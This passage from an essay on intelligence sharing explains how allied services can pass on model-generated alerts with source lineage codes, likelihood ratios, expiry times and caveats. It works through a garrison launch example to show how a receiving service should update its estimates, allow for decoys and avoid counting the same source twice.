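In the lineage record, Service A gives each source a random code when its material first arrives, and every later report that depends on that material carries the code. If reports from Services A and C both list K7, Service B knows that they share a source, but not whether K7 is a satellite or a person. The model needs its own code because reports based on different images can still share its mistakes. Each version of the model gets a new code, so Service B knows when its corrections for an older version may no longer work.

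The United States already has some of the rules and technical standards for this. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires agencies to include source references in their analytic products. ODNI also has a technical specification for recording citations, partly to track how often agencies use each source. ICD 505 requires agencies to keep AI output traceable to its inputs as far as practicable.

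Matching codes show that assessments share a source, but a shared source can also go undetected, because two services that separately obtain the same forged documents will each assign their own code. A lineage record might have exposed the link between the French and American claims about Niger, but only if the documents had carried a code before they reached both countries.

Service A needs to state whether a model detected the vehicles, translated a message, drafted the text or assigned the probability. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* distinguishes work that people could do themselves, such as finding a launcher in a photograph, from finding patterns they could not detect unaided. Service B can ask for a human check of the first kind of work, but a person may have no practical way to repeat the second, so the model's test record matters more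 there.

An expiry time limits the damage when a withdrawal fails to reach everyone. Service B should keep an expired alert for scoring but stop treating it as current. Service A still has to send corrections, because conclusions its partners drew from the alert will not expire with it. According to an ODNI list, American agencies have had a memorandum on revised and recalled intelligence products since 2020, so they would not have to start from nothing.

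Allies could enforce the forwarding duty through the third-party rule. Service B already needs Service A's consent to pass the alert to Service C, and Service A can consent only if the caveats stay attached. Existing American rules protect secrecy markings more explicitly than statements of uncertainty. ICD 505 directs agencies to design AI that carries forward the handling requirements of its data where feasible. A summary could keep the restriction to Service B but drop the warning about decoys, though this might still breach the separate standards on expressing uncertainty.

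### Why the likelihood ratio should travel

Suppose Service B has intercepted messages suggesting that the garrison is on high alert. Before Service A's report arrives, Service B puts the probability of launch preparations at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. As in the earlier crisis examples, a likelihood ratio of 18 raises that probability to 67%, and the ratio of 9.7, which allows for decoys, raises it to 52%.

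If Service A sends only "27%", Service B cannot calculate either result. A duty officer might average 10% and 27% to get about 19%, or accept the ally's 27% as the better-informed figure. Both figures are far too low. Service A reached 27% without the intercepted messages, and Service B reached 10% without the alert, so combining the evidence gives a higher probability than either service had alone.

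Service B can also use the ratio to carry over the uncertainty in Service A's tests. The range of 13% to 47% corresponds to ratios of about 7.5 to 43. Starting from 10%, Service B gets about 45% to 83%. If it would move its aircraft at 40%, it can act without waiting for better test data, unless decoys are a serious possibility.

A day without an alert is evidence too. Its likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11, which lowers Service B's probability from 10% to about 1%. If the commander hides half the preparations that the model would otherwise catch, the ratio is 0.58 and the probability falls only to 6%. If a service sends ratios only with its alerts, its partners have to guess how much to lower their estimates on days without one.

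Multiplying by the ratio gives the wrong answer when Service B's evidence is not independent of the alert. The table shows the right calculation in five situations. In all of them, Service B would get 67% if it simply multiplied its odds by 18.

| What lies behind Service B's 10% | Right calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted messages; no decoys | 1/9 × 18 | 67% |
| Intercepted messages; decoys on 5% of quiet days | 1/9 × 9.7 | 52% |
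| Intercepted messages; decoys on 20% of quiet days | 1/9 × 4.1 | 31% |
| Fuel trucks at the garrison, which can also trigger the model | 1/9 × 4.5 | 33% |
| A vague report that Service C based on the same alert | 1/49 × 18 | 27% |

In the last row, Service B has already used the alert. It should go back to 2%, its estimate before Service C's report, and count the alert only once. A matching lineage code would show Service B that it had already used the alert.

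Suppose Service B has learned from an informant that fuel trucks have arrived, and Service A's model raises false alerts on 20% of quiet days when trucks are present, instead of its usual 5%. The two services have separate sources, but the trucks explain part of the alert, so the ratio that applies is 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5. No code would reveal this problem. Service B could discover it only by asking Service A what usually causes its false alerts.

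A crisis can also change the base rate and the ratio together. The commander may display more decoys while Service B raises its estimate of real preparations. If decoys are out on 20% of quiet days, the alert raises that estimate only to 31%.

The two services must also be judging the same event. The ratio of 18 compares days when launchers are preparing to move with days when they are not. Service B can't use it to update a 10% chance of an attack, because launchers also move for exercises. If an analyst has weighed a dozen reports together, there may be no measured ratio, but the analyst can still state a starting estimate and a final one, as long as the shared report describes both as judgements.

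### What disclosure can cost

Service A may object that test conditions and lineage codes expose its sources. The likelihood ratio for an alert does not by itself reveal the model's error rates. A ratio of 18 fits a model that catches 90% of preparations with a 5% false-alert rate, but also one that catches 36% with a 2% false-alert rate. An adversary who stole the ratio could not tell how often launchers could move unseen. However, anyone who also had the ratio for a day without an alert could calculate both error rates. Service A may therefore have to choose between helping Service B interpret a day without an alert and hiding how often its model misses preparations.

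Service A can describe test conditions broadly or build a weakness into the ratio without explaining it. In winter, for example, it could send a ratio of 6, already reduced for snow, without mentioning snow. Service B would then get the right probability, 11%. But if it knew about the snow problem from elsewhere, it might cut the ratio to a third again and get 4%. A note that the ratio already allows for current weather would prevent this. If even that note would reveal too much, Service B has to take the ratio on trust.

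Lineage codes carry a similar risk. If the code K7 appears only after meetings that one foreign official attends, a partner could work out who the source is. Changing the codes daily would hide this pattern and still reveal copies that arrive on the same day, but not a copy relayed a week later. If a source is so rare that any code could identify it, Service A should withhold the code, and Service B should not count the report as independent confirmation.

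Busy readers may ignore a ten-field form, and one official interviewed by Hughes and colleagues thought a report had failed if interpreting it took any skill. Most of the form is for Service B's analysts and software, so the duty officer could get a single line: "Unchecked model alert: 27% (13% to 47%) that launchers are preparing to move today. Usual rate 2%. Decoys not ruled out. Expires 06:00." Service B's software could add the probability calculated from its own starting estimate.

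However, the technical layer has to be sent with the alert. Hughes and colleagues propose supplying detail on request, but Service A may need a day to approve an urgent request from abroad, and this alert expires by morning. Even when the full form arrives, the format cannot prevent a minister from reading only "27%" and ignoring the caveats.

Service A may also share the British worry that numbers invite false precision. It helps to give a range and to state whether the figure comes from counted cases, an analyst's judgement or a language model's own estimate. That is enough for the garrison alert, but it is less convincing for a question such as whether a foreign leader will abandon a treaty, because nobody has enough similar cases to check the range either. In such cases, Service A may not honestly be able to offer more than an official probability word and a plain account of the evidence.

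Filling in the form need not delay an urgent warning. Most entries do not change from one alert to the next, so Service A can set the base rate, likelihood ratio, test conditions and forwarding rule in advance. Software can record the time, the codes and any missing images within seconds. A person needs longer to judge whether today's vehicles look staged, so the first message can mark deception "not assessed" and an update can follow.

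This does not solve the problem when the recipient has only a minute, as the Patriot crew did in Kuwait. Allies can agree beforehand what Service B will do at each probability and which second sensor it will check. If nobody has tested this kind of warning and there is no time to check it, the officer cannot judge from the report whether to believe it, whatever its format.

### When to give no figure

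Service A should give a probability even when the range is wide. From a range of 13% to 47%, Service B can still learn that preparations are much more likely than on an ordinary day. Service A should decline to give a figure when it can't defend any useful range, for example because cloud hides most of the garrison or because the image comes from a new sensor and nobody has tested the model on it.

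A language model should not report its own stated confidence as the probability in a shared assessment unless someone has checked enough of its past figures on similar questions against what happened. The figure might still help an analyst decide what to examine, but a partner abroad could mistake it for a measured rate. The model should also not combine two reports into one probability when it is unclear whether they share a source. It can send the two estimates separately and note that they may share one.

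In each case Service A should send Service B a message explaining why there is no figure and when it expects to look again. The message can give the usual base rate as background but should not present it as today's estimate, because the commander may prefer to move under cloud. If someone at Service A sees vehicles leaving the garrison in the meantime, they can telephone Service B and describe what they saw without giving a percentage.
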